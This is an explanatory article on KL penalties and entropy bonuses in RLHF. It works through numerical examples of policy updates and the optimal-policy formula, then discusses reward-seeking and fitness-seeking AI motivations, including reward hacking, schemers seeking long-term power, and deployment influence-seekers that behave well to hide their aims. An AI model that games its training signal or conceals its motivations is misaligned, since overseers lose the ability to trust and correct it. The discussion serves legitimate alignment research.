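# KL penalties and entropy bonuses: the parts of reinforcement that a reward model never scores

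## How a reward model's score becomes a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, some procedure assigns a number to the result, and an update makes actions with high numbers more probable. Developers apply this method to language models that have already learned to predict text from large collections of documents. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT, the number comes from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. The update can also depend on other terms. Many training runs have included a KL penalty, which penalizes the language model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself, and some have included an entropy bonus, which rewards it for staying unpredictable.

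*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic process in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Last, they optimise the language model against the reward model. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus are part of this third step.

### Probabilities, and distances between them

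A language model writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of a word. Given a prompt x and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The model in training is the policy, written π, after the general term for a rule that gives each situation a set of action probabilities. Its probability for a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of the tokens:

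π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × …

Suppose a response has four tokens, including the end marker, and the policy gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. The probability of the whole response is their product, 0.108.

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen language model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. It writes nothing during training. The training code runs the policy's response through it to find out how probable the same text would have been. Suppose it gives the four tokens 0.25, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, for a product of about 0.034. The policy is then 3.2 times as likely as the reference model to write this response, and the log-ratio is the natural logarithm of that factor:

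log-ratio = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = log 3.2 = 1.16 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, which here are 0.69, 0.69, −0.22 and 0. A token's log-ratio is negative when the policy gives the token a lower probability than the reference model does.

KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average log-ratio over text that the policy itself writes:

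KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y sampled from π

If there are only two possible tokens, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 while the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the log-ratios are 0.69 and −0.41. Their average under the policy, which is the KL divergence, is 0.14 nats. Single log-ratios can be negative, but the divergence cannot, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The average is taken over the policy's own text, so the penalty is large where the policy often writes things that the reference model gives low probability, as Lambert points out in *Regularization*. Text that the reference model gives high probability but the policy has stopped writing adds little to the penalty directly.

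Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is, with no second model involved:

H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)]

For two tokens at 0.5 each it is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options. At 0.9 and 0.1 it drops to 0.33.

### One response through a training step

The score r is the reward model's output for a finished response, say 2.00 for the four tokens above. The training code multiplies the log-ratio by a coefficient β and subtracts the result. With β at 0.05 the charge is 0.058, which leaves a penalised reward of 1.94:

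penalised reward = r(x, y) − β × log-ratio

Implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimization, the algorithm in most early RLHF work) usually compute this reward token by token. Each token receives its own share of the KL penalty, and the end marker also receives the reward model's score, so the rewards for the four tokens in the example are −0.035, −0.035, +0.011 and +2.00. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes the same method. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of an earlier OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, plots these rewards for one response from a real run, with a reward model score of 4.50 at the end marker and KL penalties at all the other tokens.

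A reward of 1.94 means little until one knows what the policy normally earns on that prompt. The code therefore subtracts a baseline, which may be the prediction of a further network, the value model, or the average over other responses to the same prompt. What remains is the advantage:

A = penalised reward − baseline = 1.94 − 1.50 = 0.44

The advantage can be negative even when the score is positive. Another response with a penalised reward of 1.20 would have an advantage of −0.30, so the update would make it less likely. As *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) explains, subtracting a baseline that depends only on the situation, not the action, reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

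The last operation is the policy gradient, which turns the advantage into a change of weights. Write θ for the policy's weights. The gradient of log π(y|x) is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the probability of y fastest, and the update moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to A:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇_θ log π(y|x)

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, each with probability 0.5. The network computes these probabilities from raw outputs called logits. If the code adjusted the logits directly, with a step size of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.44, it would raise the chosen token's logit by 0.1 × 0.44 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.022 and lower the other's by the same amount. The chosen token's probability would rise from 0.500 to 0.511. Real updates change weights that all tokens and prompts share, and they average over a batch of responses (512 in the Reddit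 reproduction), so the effect on one response depends partly on the others. PPO also estimates a separate advantage for each token, whereas this example treats the whole response as one action.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Reward model | 2.00 |
| Log-ratio | Training code, from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model | 1.16 |
| Penalised reward | Training code, with β = 0.05 | 1.94 |
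| Baseline | Value model, or an average over other responses | 1.50 |
| Advantage | Training code | 0.44 |

### The standard objective

Averaged over prompts and responses, the penalised reward gives the objective that most work on RLHF starts from:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The reward model computes only r, from the prompt and the finished response, so two policies that give the same response to a prompt get the same score, however likely each was to produce it. The training code computes the second term, the KL penalty. Developers who want an entropy bonus add α H(π), where α is a separate coefficient, and the training code computes this term from the policy's probabilities alone.

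Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe β as setting how much reward justifies a departure of a given size from the reference model. They also note that one can include the penalty in the reward itself, as the penalised reward does. Unlike an ordinary reward, this one contains the policy's own probabilities, so it changes as the policy learns.

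### Where the added terms came from

Entropy bonuses are older than language-model RLHF. Mnih and colleagues, who trained networks to play Atari games and navigate mazes, credit the idea to 1991 work by Ronald Williams and Jing Peng. A policy that finds a passable action early can become nearly certain to choose it and stop trying others. Mnih and colleagues added the policy's entropy to the objective to discourage this, and they report that it improved exploration. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) includes the bonus as an optional term for the same reason, but leaves it out of its comparison on simulated robots.

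The PPO paper also tested a KL penalty, which measured divergence from the policy just before the current update to keep any single update from being too large. Unlike the penalty in RLHF, it did not limit how far the policy could move over many updates. After each update, the algorithm halved the penalty's weight, β, if the divergence was below two thirds of a target, and doubled it if the divergence was above one and a half times the target. PPO's better-known method, clipping, does a similar job by removing the incentive to move an action's probability more than about 20% from its value at sampling time. Clipping did somewhat better on seven simulated robot tasks, with a normalised score of 0.82 against 0.74 for the best adaptive penalty. With neither method, the score was −0.39, worse than a random policy.

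The penalty against a fixed reference model was first used in sequence generation to produce music. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) began with a recurrent network, an older type of sequence model, that had learned to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered, so the researchers wanted to reward it for obeying rules of music theory. But the rules did not fully describe good music, and ordinary reinforcement learning would have overwritten what the network had learned from real melodies. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the network and maximised E[r]/c − KL(π‖π_ref), the standard objective with c in place of β. The method came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller is penalised for deviating from a default behaviour.

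They also tried something simpler, adding the frozen copy's log-probability to the reward, and this leads to a policy that always picks the single best note. The KL version does not, because the divergence contains the policy's entropy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −E[log π_ref(y|x)] − H(π)

In the two-token example, the cross-entropy is 0.84 nats and the entropy is 0.69. Their difference before rounding is the 0.14 nats found earlier. A KL penalty therefore already includes an entropy bonus.

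*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a large pretrained language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, with a reward model trained on human choices. The KL term served three purposes. It acted as an entropy bonus, it kept the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores could be trusted, and, in tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation, it kept the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, and with a sentiment classifier supplying the score, the policy reached an average rating of 99.97% positive by writing strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced more varied gibberish, so the penalty preserved the language by keeping the policy close to a model that could already write.

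A fixed β gave Ziegler and colleagues trouble, because runs that differed only in their random seed could end at quite different divergences and were hard to compare. For some experiments they let a controller adjust β towards a target:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

The target divergence was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 13, the relative error of 0.3 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%. The penalty on a response therefore depends on both the response and how far the policy as a whole has drifted. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, practitioners later returned to a small fixed β, or to no KL term in many recipes for reasoning models.

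By 2022 the KL penalty was a standard part of training with a reward model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT team applied it at every token, penalizing divergence from the instruction-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started. They said this was "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", which means raising scores past the point where they still track what people want. Some of their models also received a bonus, likewise not scored by any reward model, for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. The team added it because performance on public language benchmarks had fallen.

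Korbak and colleagues think that overoptimisation is only part of the reason for the penalty. They argue that even with a perfect reward model, the policy that maximises expected score alone would put all its probability on the top-scoring response (or share it among several that tie), and a language model that can write only one thing is of little use. When the score is reliable, as with an automatic check of a mathematical answer, there is less reason to guard against a faulty reward model but still as much reason to preserve variety.

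In either role, the penalty discourages drift but does not forbid it. In the Reddit reproduction, with β at 0.05, two runs of a one-billion-parameter model drifted by about 50 and 85 nats, which subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points from the reward. The reward model's score rose by more than that, so the penalised reward still went up. Meanwhile, the summaries degenerated into words run together without spaces, and a GPT model acting as judge preferred them to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

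More often, the penalty matters when responses have similar scores. The response from the worked example has a score of 2.00 and a log-ratio of 1.16, so the reward model ranks it above a response with a score of 1.97 and a log-ratio of zero. With β at 0.05, however, the second response has the larger penalised reward, 1.97 against 1.94, and so the larger advantage. An agent that wanted a high score would choose the first response, but an agent that aimed at whatever training strengthens would also have to consider the added terms.

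## Agents that pursue the score and agents that pursue reinforcement

A score-seeker chooses whatever it expects the reward model or grader to score highly. A reinforcement-seeker chooses whatever it expects the whole training update to make more likely. Reinforcement here means how much the update, counting every term, raises or lowers the probability of what the model just did. An influence-seeker wants its own way of thinking to keep shaping the model's behaviour by any means, including means outside training, such as passing a developer's inspection.

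Most writing on the subject uses the term "reward-seekers" without separating agents that pursue the score from agents that pursue reinforcement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The graders in the paper are reward models, evaluation graders and monitors, none of which normally computes a KL penalty, so its reward-seeker is close to a score-seeker. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual reward-seeker as maximising "reward that reinforces their current action in RL". This treats reward and reinforcement as one quantity, which is nearly true in the simplest kind of training.

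### Placing motivations on a causal graph

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published a framework in December 2025 that makes the difference easier to state. Their behavioral selection model treats an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence what it does. One pattern might be a narrow rule for handling a certain kind of faulty test, and another might be a general disposition to do whatever seems likely to earn reward. Training changes how much influence each pattern has. Under the model, the patterns most likely to drive an AI's behaviour in deployment are those that caused the actions that most increased their own influence during training.

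Mallen and Shlegeris compare patterns by drawing a graph of causes and effects. In their example, an AI is learning to write code. Its actions affect how many tests the code passes and how highly a reward model rates it, and these two numbers add up to the reward for the episode, which is roughly one attempt at a task. A higher reward leads the training algorithm to strengthen the pattern that produced the actions. This gives the pattern influence in deployment, when the AI does useful work, and that influence has further consequences, such as long-term power.

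A motivation can aim at any point on this graph. Its survival depends on whether pursuing that point also gets it selected, meaning that it gains influence. For example, an AI might want a high number in the log file where the training code records rewards. If it can edit the file, it will, but the motivation gains no influence because training does not read the log. If it cannot, its best option is to pass the tests, which also raises the reward used in training, so the update strengthens the motivation.

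Three families of motivation can do as well as possible on this graph. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. They include score-seekers, reinforcement-seekers and influence-seekers, which differ in which point near the end of the chain they care about. Schemers want a consequence of that influence, such as long-term power, and pursue influence as a means. Kludges are collections of narrower motives that happen to produce the same behaviour together. All three families can behave identically throughout training, so you can't tell from good training performance which one has formed.

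### Reward, return and selection

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, January 2026) describes several kinds of fitness-seeker. The most familiar is the reward-on-the-episode seeker, which chooses actions that lead to more reward on the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a transcript. If developers have a model check its own work and reward the check separately, the check is a separate episode. He doesn't insist on exactly what such an agent wants, which could be the number that the training algorithm uses or something immediately before it, such as "the score the reward-model would assign".

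His next type starts from a detail of the algorithm. Basic policy-gradient training reinforces an action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards that come from that point on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A return-on-the-action seeker wants this sum to be high for the action it is taking now and does not care about the returns on the episode's other actions. If a single reward arrives at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, so this agent behaves exactly like a reward-on-the-episode seeker.

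The two kinds of agent can behave differently when different actions earn different rewards. Mallen's example is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that adds an overseer's approval of each action to the return on that action. An agent that cared only about the finished program might propose a plan that the overseer dislikes, if the plan would make the program better. A return-on-the-action seeker would drop the plan if the overseer's disapproval lowered the action's return by more than the better program raised it. A KL penalty applied to each token also makes returns differ. In the four-token example, the undiscounted return is 1.94 for the first token and 2.01 for the third, because the third token's return excludes the penalties on the two before it. Unequal returns do not always create conflict between actions, though. Mallen notes that with ordinary discounting,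 an agent seeking the return on one action has no reason to stop itself from seeking the return on the next.

Mallen takes the return-seeking agent seriously because return lies between reward and selection on the graph. Reward affects the update only through return, so once an action's return is known, the episode's reward does not help predict how strongly training will reinforce that action. When pursuing return and pursuing reward lead to different actions, training therefore favours the agent that pursues return.

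An action with a higher return can also be selected for less strongly, and Mallen's example is clipping. PPO clips the change in an action's probability at about 20%, and beyond that point a higher return brings no further reinforcement. Suppose one action reliably earns a return of 1 above the baseline, which is already enough to raise its probability by the full 20%. A second action earns 10 above the baseline 15% of the time and otherwise only matches it. The second action has the higher expected advantage, 1.5 against 1, so an agent that wants return takes it. But training raises that action's probability only when it earns the 10, for an average rise of 3%, against 20% for the first action. A pattern that cared directly about its own future influence would choose the first action and be reinforced more.

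Real clipping is less strict than in this illustration. It matters only when the optimiser takes enough steps on one batch of responses to reach the limit, and even then the optimiser can go past it. Mallen also allows for a less exotic outcome, in which the agent still cares about return, but only up to a cap. If it ignored any return more than 1 above the baseline, it would value the gamble at 0.15 and choose the safe action without caring about influence.

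The last of his main types, the deployment influence-seeker, tries to be the pattern that runs in deployment, even if that means giving up reward. An "honest test" would separate it from the others. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training in an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-on-the-episode seeker that believed the offer would take it, even knowing that the developers might then not deploy it. The influence-seeker would behave well to hide its motivation. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen calls this the fitness-seeking motivation that comes closest to scheming. He also expects much of the danger to come from AIs that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign, so these types are not predictions of pure cases.

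His types correspond only roughly to the agents defined above:

| Agent | What it wants | Mallen's closest type | How they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-seeker | A high score from the reward model or grader | Reward-on-the-episode seeker | His type also covers agents that want the reward after deductions |
| Reinforcement-seeker | A strong push from the whole update | Return-on-the-action seeker | Return omits any term that enters the update separately |
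| Influence-seeker | Lasting influence for its own way of thinking | Deployment influence-seeker | His type cares about influence in deployment in particular |

*Fitness-Seekers* does not discuss KL penalties or entropy bonuses, so the idea that an agent might take them into account is an extension of Mallen's argument. When the training code deducts the KL penalty from the reward, as PPO implementations usually do, the deduction is part of the return, so a return-on-the-action seeker has a reason to care about it by Mallen's definition. When a term enters the update separately, only an agent that looks beyond return has such a reason. That case resembles clipping, where the size of the update also depends on something other than return. The behavioral selection model could include this case too. Mallen and Shlegeris assume an idealised policy gradient in which reward alone accounts for selection,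 but they say that quirks of real algorithms could add other pressures, which could be added to the model's graph.

### The objection that training builds habits, not goals

All these agents pursue some quantity in the training process. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning gives no general reason to expect an agent to pursue any such quantity. His claim that reward is not the optimization target is about policy-gradient methods, including PPO.

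His argument begins with the fact that the training code uses reward only to compute weight updates. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes the same point by imagining training from the model's side. The model would wake with no memories, take some actions, lose consciousness and wake again, slightly more inclined to act in some ways than before. It would never receive a reward. Training uses reward to select weights, so comparing the model to a dog that works for biscuits is misleading.

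Turner then argues that the update strengthens the computations that were active when the robot was reinforced. Suppose a person presses a button to reinforce a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens computations such as recognising litter, reaching for it and letting go over the bin. When the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it should want to press it. Its decisions come from computations about rubbish, since no thought about the button has ever led to reinforcement. The robot can also predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores litter, so if it cares about tidying, it has a reason not to press it.

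Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but that is not people's overriding aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward in training. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours an agent that seeks red objects just as much as one that seeks reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume conditions, such as trying every action, that no real-world agent meets. For example, people avoid addiction to many drugs by never taking them.

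The objection applies at least as strongly to an agent that cares about its KL penalty. If a model starts opening its answers with a phrase that the reference model would rarely use, the penalty lowers the advantage of those answers, and the phrase becomes rarer. This can happen without the model knowing that a reference model exists. The model has also had less chance to learn about the penalty than about the score, because tasks often contain clues about how someone will grade them but rarely contain clues about the log-ratio. On Turner's view, training need not produce either a score-seeker or a reinforcement-seeker, and adding a KL penalty or an entropy bonus changes only which habits training produces.

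### Why a reward-like goal might form anyway

Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. In 2022 he reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent would not yet know what reward was. But language models have read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before that training begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that an update could strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. His standard is demanding because it requires an agent to reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues ask only whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behavior, so a model could meet their standard without meeting Turner's.

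The main positive argument for reward-like goals is their generality. When reward and the intended task diverge, as when a test contains a mistake, an agent that works out what will earn reward does better than one that simply does the task. An agent that relies on a collection of habits can match it only where training has already supplied the right habit. In an unfamiliar environment, those habits may give no guidance or bad guidance, but an agent can still benefit from working out what the grader will accept. The update then strengthens the computation behind that reasoning, whether the task is mathematics, coding or conversation. Højmark and colleagues describe tracking the grader's preferences as a general strategy that scores well across many environments, and they expect longer training to make models more likely to find it. Their measurements on successive versions of an OpenAI model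 support that expectation.

Mallen also argues from simplicity. A fitness-seeker needs only one goal for every context, while a schemer must also retain the condition that it seeks reward only as long as doing so serves its long-term aim. If that condition never affects behaviour in training, it may fade, leaving a plain fitness-seeker.

The simplicity argument is inconclusive because a general goal also takes up capacity. It saves capacity only if it replaces many separate habits, and it does not replace the skills needed to write a working program or a good paragraph. If it replaces only a disposition to do well on tests, the network may as well learn that disposition. Turner's point about red objects also still holds, since the training signal fits many goals equally well. The replies do show that a reward-like goal is among the things training could easily produce, which no longer looks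 far-fetched in a model that already understands grading.

People also dispute how many algorithms Turner's claim covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This dispute matters less here because the methods considered are mostly policy-gradient methods, for which Turner's claim is strongest.

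The case for a reinforcement-seeker is weaker than the case for a score-seeker. An agent that works out what a grader rewards can turn failure into success on a whole task. If it also works out what the entire update will strengthen, it gains only the difference that the added terms make, which in the earlier example decided between responses with scores of 2.00 and 1.97. By Mallen's reasoning about return, training would favour an agent that took this further step, but only by that margin, and only if the agent could estimate the added terms. In the usual set-up, a policy also begins training as a copy of its reference model, so it writes like that model from the start without needing a goal to do so.

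However, Mallen points out that a return-seeker does not have to calculate its return before every action. Most of the reasoning can be "cached", meaning that the agent has absorbed the conclusions and acts on them directly. It is still a return-seeker if it also tends to do what raises return in new situations. He concedes that limits on computation make this less plausible when each action is a single token. A KL penalty applied at every token is such a case, so an agent that cared about it would probably have to rely on a general sense of what sounds like its earlier self.

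### Three claims about closeness

Such a general sense makes it hard to tell a habit from a goal, and a statement such as "the penalty makes the model want to stay near its reference model" can conflate three different claims.

One claim is that training favours staying close to the reference model. This claim is about the update, and anyone can check it by looking in the code for a KL penalty with β above zero.

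Another claim is that the trained model tends to stay close to where it started. This is a claim about behaviour, which we can test by measuring the KL divergence. It does not follow from the first claim, since both runs in the Reddit summarisation experiment drifted by 50 nats or more with the penalty switched on. It can also be true when the first is false, because a short training run with small updates will end near where it began even if nothing penalises drift.

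Public discussion of the KL penalty has mostly concerned these two kinds of agent. *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asks why language models produce fewer bizarre solutions than the game-playing systems of the 2010s did. The stock example is a device that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and blows the building up. One reason may be that modern algorithms limit how far each update can move the policy's probabilities, so a model is unlikely to try the explosion unless similar strategies have already worked for it. This account treats closeness as a restraint that training imposes on the model, and does not suggest that the model might want it. A commenter thinks the KL term works mostly at the level of sentences and does little to regulate long-term plans or preferences, so a model could still cheat on its task in long, beautifully written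 paragraphs.

Only the third claim, that the model values closeness, is about motivation. Højmark and colleagues make the same distinction for reward. A model can consistently take high-reward actions without reasoning about reward or representing it internally, and they call it reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grading process guide what it does. To test this, they give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and check whether each copy's behaviour follows its belief. Their experiments involve graders, not reference models, but one can apply the same criterion. Changing a model's beliefs about the penalty should not change what it writes if it stays close out of habit, but if it values closeness, its choices should depend on what it believes the reference model would write, or on whether it believes anyone is penalising the difference.

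A reinforcement-seeker values closeness to its reference model as a means to reinforcement, because the update takes that closeness into account. If it became convinced that the developers had set β to zero, it would have no more reason than a score-seeker to resemble the reference model. A model that valued the resemblance for its own sake would still try to stay close.

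## The KL penalty as a deduction from the reward

PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward before they compute advantages, so the penalty affects the weights through the advantages, as the score does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposed a simpler alternative to PPO, describes this subtraction as the standard approach. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has an exact formula, and most of what a reinforcement-seeker would prefer follows from it.

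In this invented example, a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model writes A with probability 0.70, B with 0.29 and C with 0.01, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 4. β is 1, far higher than usual, to make the effects easy to see. The table treats each whole response as one action and shows its penalised reward under four policies.

| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | A | B | C | Average under the policy |
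|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 (the start) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 1.24 | 1.68 | 2.39 | 1.47 |
| 0.414, 0.467, 0.119 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.97 | 0.09 | 1.08 |

At the start the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the penalised rewards equal the scores. With the average as the baseline, the advantages are −0.32, 0.68 and 2.68, and the update makes A rarer and the other two more common. By the second row the policy writes C five times as often as the reference model. The log-ratio of C is log 5, or 1.61, which lowers its penalised reward from 4 to 2.39. The log-ratio of A is now negative, so the penalty term slightly raises its reward.

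In the third row the three penalised rewards are equal, and no policy has a higher average penalised reward. The policy in the last row has a much higher average score, 2.80 against 1.82, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.72 nats. After the deduction, its average is lower than the untrained model's.

### Deriving the best policy

Ziegler and colleagues gave the formula for the best policy in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, supplied a short proof, which takes only a few lines of algebra. With the prompt held fixed, the score r(y) can also be written as β log exp(r(y)/β), and the penalised reward becomes a single logarithm:

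r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = −β log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it adds up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z fixes that and defines a new policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In the example the three products are 1.90, 2.14 and 0.55. They add up to 4.59, and dividing by that total gives 0.414, 0.467 and 0.119, the probabilities in the third row. Putting π* back into the first equation gives

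penalised reward of y = β log Z + β log[π*(y)/π(y)]

and averaging this over the policy's own responses gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term cannot be negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) presents this identity as an exact measure of how far a policy falls short of the maximum. For the last row of the table, the shortfall is 1.52 − 1.08 = 0.44, which is the KL divergence of that policy from π*.

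The equal rewards in the third row follow from the same equation. When π equals π*, the last logarithm is zero for every response, so every penalised reward is β log Z, here 1.524. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this property generation consistency. They also prove that, among policies that can generate the same responses as the reference model, only π* makes all the penalised rewards equal.

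That meant they could train a model by reducing the variance of the penalised reward across responses to the same prompt to zero, instead of raising its average. They tried this on competition mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and β at 0.001. Their method improved test performance by about 7% over the starting model, compared with about 4% for an ordinary policy gradient with the same penalty.

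### The optimum as a Bayesian update

In their paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as the result of updating a belief. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula for π* has the same form. The reference model's probability for a response is the prior, exp(r/β) corresponds to the probability of the evidence, and dividing by Z rescales the results. The evidence is the assumption that the response is good, as measured by the score.

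exp(r/β) can be a probability only if no score is above zero. Adding a constant to every score changes Z but not π*, so we can subtract 4 from each score in the example to get −3, −2 and 0. The exponentials are then 0.05, 0.135 and 1. Suppose a reviewer reads responses drawn from the reference model and accepts A 5% of the time, B 13.5% of the time and C always. The reviewer accepts about 8.4% of the responses, and of those 41% are A, 47% are B and 12% are C. These are the probabilities of π*, obtained without any training. Korbak and colleagues note that filtering a model's output is another way to approximate such a posterior. Training with a KL penalty approximates it by variational inference, which searches for the network weights whose distribution is closest to the posterior.

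The forum version of their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives an example of training without the prior. Researchers trained a language model with a score of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other. One mention earned the full score, but the model ended up writing "Paris" as often as it could. Under the formula for π*, every text that mentions Paris becomes more probable by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. The ratio of texts that mention it once to texts that mention it ten times therefore stays the same as in the reference model.

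Readers of the forum version disagreed about whether anyone should want this posterior. One argued that the best action is not random, that training should often aim for a policy with no entropy, and that a developer who wants variety should include it in the score. This reader considered staying close to the original distribution a hack. Another replied that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on something like whether a model is telling the truth, so it matters that the result is still the original model conditioned on something. The authors replied that it depends on whether the language model is meant to make decisions or to model a distribution over texts. They conceded that for a decision-maker, closeness to the original may have only instrumental value.

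The algebra holds whichever side is right. In practice, it helps distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The score and β may define a bad posterior, or training may fail to reach a good one. The algebra gives little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't explain why, as researchers at Anthropic found, the average score in RLHF runs rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

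### How β changes the optimum

Z cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves a simple rule for their relative probabilities:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that a linear difference in score becomes an exponential difference in probability. For C and A in the example, the reference ratio is 1 to 70 and the score difference is 3. At β = 1 the exponential is about 20, so C is still less likely than A. Reducing β changes the balance quickly:

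| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.677 | 0.310 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.467 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.312 | 0.587 |
| 0.1 | below 0.00000001 | 0.00000006 | 0.99999994 |

C becomes the most probable response once β falls below about 0.59. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes C almost every time. The penalised rewards are still equal, at 3.54 each, but this matters little in practice because the policy almost never writes the other two responses.

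Changing β does not affect the relative probabilities of responses with the same score. If a fourth response also scored 4 and the reference model generated it a tenth as often as C, the optimal policy would also generate it a tenth as often as C at every value of β. Such ties are common when a checker marks answers only right or wrong, and GX-Chen and colleagues see them as a reason training loses variety even when it works as designed. They propose raising the score of good answers that the reference model rarely generates.

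For right-or-wrong scores, the optimum at very small β is close to the reference model restricted to right answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network unable to represent that target exactly will end up with a narrower distribution. When β is small, any gain in the share of right answers outweighs any loss of closeness to the reference model, so a policy that repeats a few safe answers can score higher than one that keeps the reference model's variety but makes more mistakes. This prediction is qualitative and doesn't specify how narrow a given network would become.

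In practice, β also affects how fast the policy changes. Tang and colleagues varied β on the mathematics problems and found that larger values slowed improvement but produced more improvement per nat of divergence.

### A reward that depends on the policy

The penalised reward changes as the policy learns because, according to the forum post, the KL term rewards text that is likely under the reference model and unlikely under the policy. In the example, the second row differs from the first only because the policy's probabilities have changed.

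A change in the weights alters both how often the policy writes each response and, through the KL deduction, the reward that each response earns. An exact gradient would need a term for each effect, but Korbak and colleagues show in the distribution-matching paper that the second term averages to zero. Suppose that at π = (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) an update moves 0.01 of probability from A to C. The log-probability of A falls by about 0.018 and that of C rises by about 0.2. Weighted by how often the policy writes each response, these changes are −0.01 and +0.01, which sum to zero. The training code can therefore treat the deduction as a constant for each response, and the gradient will still be correct on average.

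This convenience depends on using the log-ratio itself. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares it with another estimate of the KL divergence, known as K3, which has the same average but usually less noise:

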